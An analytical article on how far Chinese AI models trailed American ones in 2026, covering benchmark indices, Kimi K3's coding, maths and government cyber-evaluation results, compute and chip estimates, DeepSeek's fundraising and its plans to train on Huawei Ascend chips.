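Epoch AI's capabilities index also combines many tests. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By its count, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by only four months since January 2026.

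Such figures depend on how the lag is measured. Labs release models every few months, so two models rarely have the same score, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if compared with GPT-5, or five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

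Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. K2.6 scored 4% below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index. But Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 4% gap represents almost six months of progress.

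### Kimi K3 and the estimates of late 2026

Kimi K3 briefly seemed to close the gap in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), based on which results people preferred. But The Decoder reported that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest problems of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models came close to 90%.

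K3 also did much worse than the leading American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average.

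Older Chinese models had looked better on smaller hacking tasks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models on these tasks, and somewhat further behind on long simulated attacks. Long tasks may widen the gap because a model has to get many steps right in a row.

The same may be true of office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria, so a model that gets most of the work right can still fail. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash passed 1.2% of the time, and K3 never passed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed only 3.2% of the time, so the results are clearer evidence of a large lead for Anthropic's models than of a gap between the United States and China.

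K3 seems to have been ordinary progress achieved with a much larger model. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

Huxiu reported that, by October, some people in the industry thought the gap had grown from about three months at K3's launch to between six and 12 months. They blamed American labs' measures against distillation, such as hiding their models' reasoning. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months.

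### Why a large compute gap makes a short delay

Wang also estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, matching a year-old American model takes a fifteenth of the leaders' current compute. A constant sevenfold shortage therefore corresponds to a delay of

ln(7) / ln(15) = 0.72 years

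or just under nine months.

V4-Pro used less compute than this trend would predict. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times V4-Pro's pre-training compute, though it labels the estimate speculative. If CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, eight months of ordinary progress in algorithms would explain a factor of two. The remaining factor of more than three could come from DeepSeek's own methods, distillation or an error in the estimate for GPT-5. But by the time DeepSeek matched GPT-5, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

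### Too few chips for users

In November 2026 DeepSeek began to limit free users of its chatbot. It cut off long conversations, and users noticed daily caps and a new limit on message length, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). DeepSeek did this to save computing power, even though it had spent two years reducing how much it needed to process long texts.

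Cheaper tokens can increase the total compute that users need. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Suppose a new form of attention cuts the compute per token to a quarter, and the price falls with it. The effect on total compute depends on how strongly demand responds:

| Tokens used after the price cut | Total compute |
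|---|---|
| 2 times as many | half as much |
| 4 times as many | unchanged |
| 8 times as many | twice as much |

An eightfold increase is plausible because low prices make new uses affordable. A chatbot may read a few thousand tokens to answer a question, while an agent that consults 50,000 tokens of code and notes at each of 100 steps reads 5 million. Caching avoids recomputing most of them, but each conversation still takes up memory. *DeepSeek-V4* presents more efficient long contexts as a way to make longer tasks and reasoning feasible.

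The November limits fit this explanation but do not prove it. DeepSeek may instead have gained users or moved chips from serving to research.

Larger models are also harder to serve. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each, the memory of about 18 H800s, not counting the memory needed for conversations. CAISI lists V4-Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, six and eight times what DeepSeek charged for V3.2-Exp. The increase may partly reflect a better and larger model, and partly a shortage of chips to run it on.

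### What DeepSeek's money buys

In June 2026, DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time. It raised around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of $59.2 billion, with about 20 billion yuan coming from Liang, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in the first round. These details come from a report by The Information, as summarised by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round during fundraising, partly because Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive in China and partly to prepare for a possible collapse of the AI boom.

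During those four months, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan ($2.8 million), more than five times the price in most countries. The B300 is too powerful to qualify for the case-by-case licences that the United States introduced in January 2026, so the price probably includes a large premium for getting around the controls.

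The entire second round would buy about 44,000 B300s at 19 million yuan per server, or 220,000 at a fifth of that price. A B300 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 in BF16, so 44,000 of them equal roughly 100,000 H100s. That is five times the fleet Liang reportedly described to investors, but about 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Huawei's chips are much cheaper than Nvidia's. Huxiu cites a September Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for about $2.56 billion. That is about $16,000 per chip, compared with about $350,000 for each B300 in a Chinese server. The B300's peak FP8 speed is about 4.5 times the Ascend's, so the Ascend costs roughly a fifth as much for the same peak speed, though the two prices may not cover the same equipment.

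### Training on Huawei's chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia's chips for training.

DeepSeek has since made more of its software work on Ascend chips. V4's combined expert kernel runs on them, and DeepSeek has published Ascend versions of its programs for matrix multiplication, attention and communication. It plans to start pre-training its next model on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026, according to Huxiu, citing The Information. The September report described those chips as mainly for running models, so the plan may still change.

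The 950DT suits text generation better than training. It can perform 10¹⁵ FP8 operations and read 4 TB from memory each second, or 250 operations per byte, compared with about 590 for the H800. It has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 but only 22% of its FP8 speed.

Failures also matter much more in training. When a company serves a model, each group of chips holds its own copy, so a failure affects only that group's users. In training, all the chips work on the same batch, so if one fails, the rest have to stop and the software restarts from the last saved state. Huawei claims that a group of 1,000 chips runs for an average of 300 hours between failures. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 16,000 would fail every 19 hours, or about 70 times in a run as long as V3's. Nvidia's clusters have the same problem, but engineers have had years to build recovery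 tools for them.

Huxiu also stresses that communication slows as more chips share the experts. In DeepSeek's tests on Ascend chips, results came back from the experts at 347 gigabytes a second with eight chips and 278 with 128. But by DeepSeek's rule for V4-Pro's experts, 278 gigabytes a second is enough for a chip doing about 1,700 trillion operations a second, well above the 950DT's peak. Within one group of closely linked chips, this slowdown should therefore matter less than failures do, though traffic between groups could still be a bottleneck.

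Huawei trained Pangu, a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on a cluster of about 10,000 older Ascend chips at about 41% utilisation, so large-scale training on its chips is possible. Huawei has also described a test on its newer system that trained a model the size of V4-Flash, but has not said how many chips it used or how efficiently they ran.

If the plan succeeds, DeepSeek will have far more compute for training. If they ran at 17% of their peak FP8 throughput, as V3's training did, 160,000 of the new chips could do ten times the computation of V4-Pro's pre-training in about six weeks. But delivery will take at least 18 months, and Huxiu cites an estimate that the order would use up about 40% of a year's production. Other Chinese labs would have to compete for the rest.

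### Delays reported in November 2026

Chinese labs still rely mainly on Nvidia chips for pre-training. According to industry research cited by Huxiu, Moonshot does about 70% of its frontier pre-training on GB200 and GB300 chips rented abroad, and most of the rest on Nvidia chips in China. The November 2026 rule on rented chips therefore threatens most of its pre-training capacity.

The Business Times reported on 26 November, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters and had been due for release that month. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly have caused the original delay.

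Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. It did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions about GLM-5.5.

The doubling of Moonshot's release gap, from six months to 12 or more, is only a forecast from the same unnamed sources, and it assumes the company loses all access to chips abroad. K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would slip from about January 2027 to July 2027 at the earliest. American models would gain another seven points on Epoch's index in those six months if the frontier kept up its recent pace.
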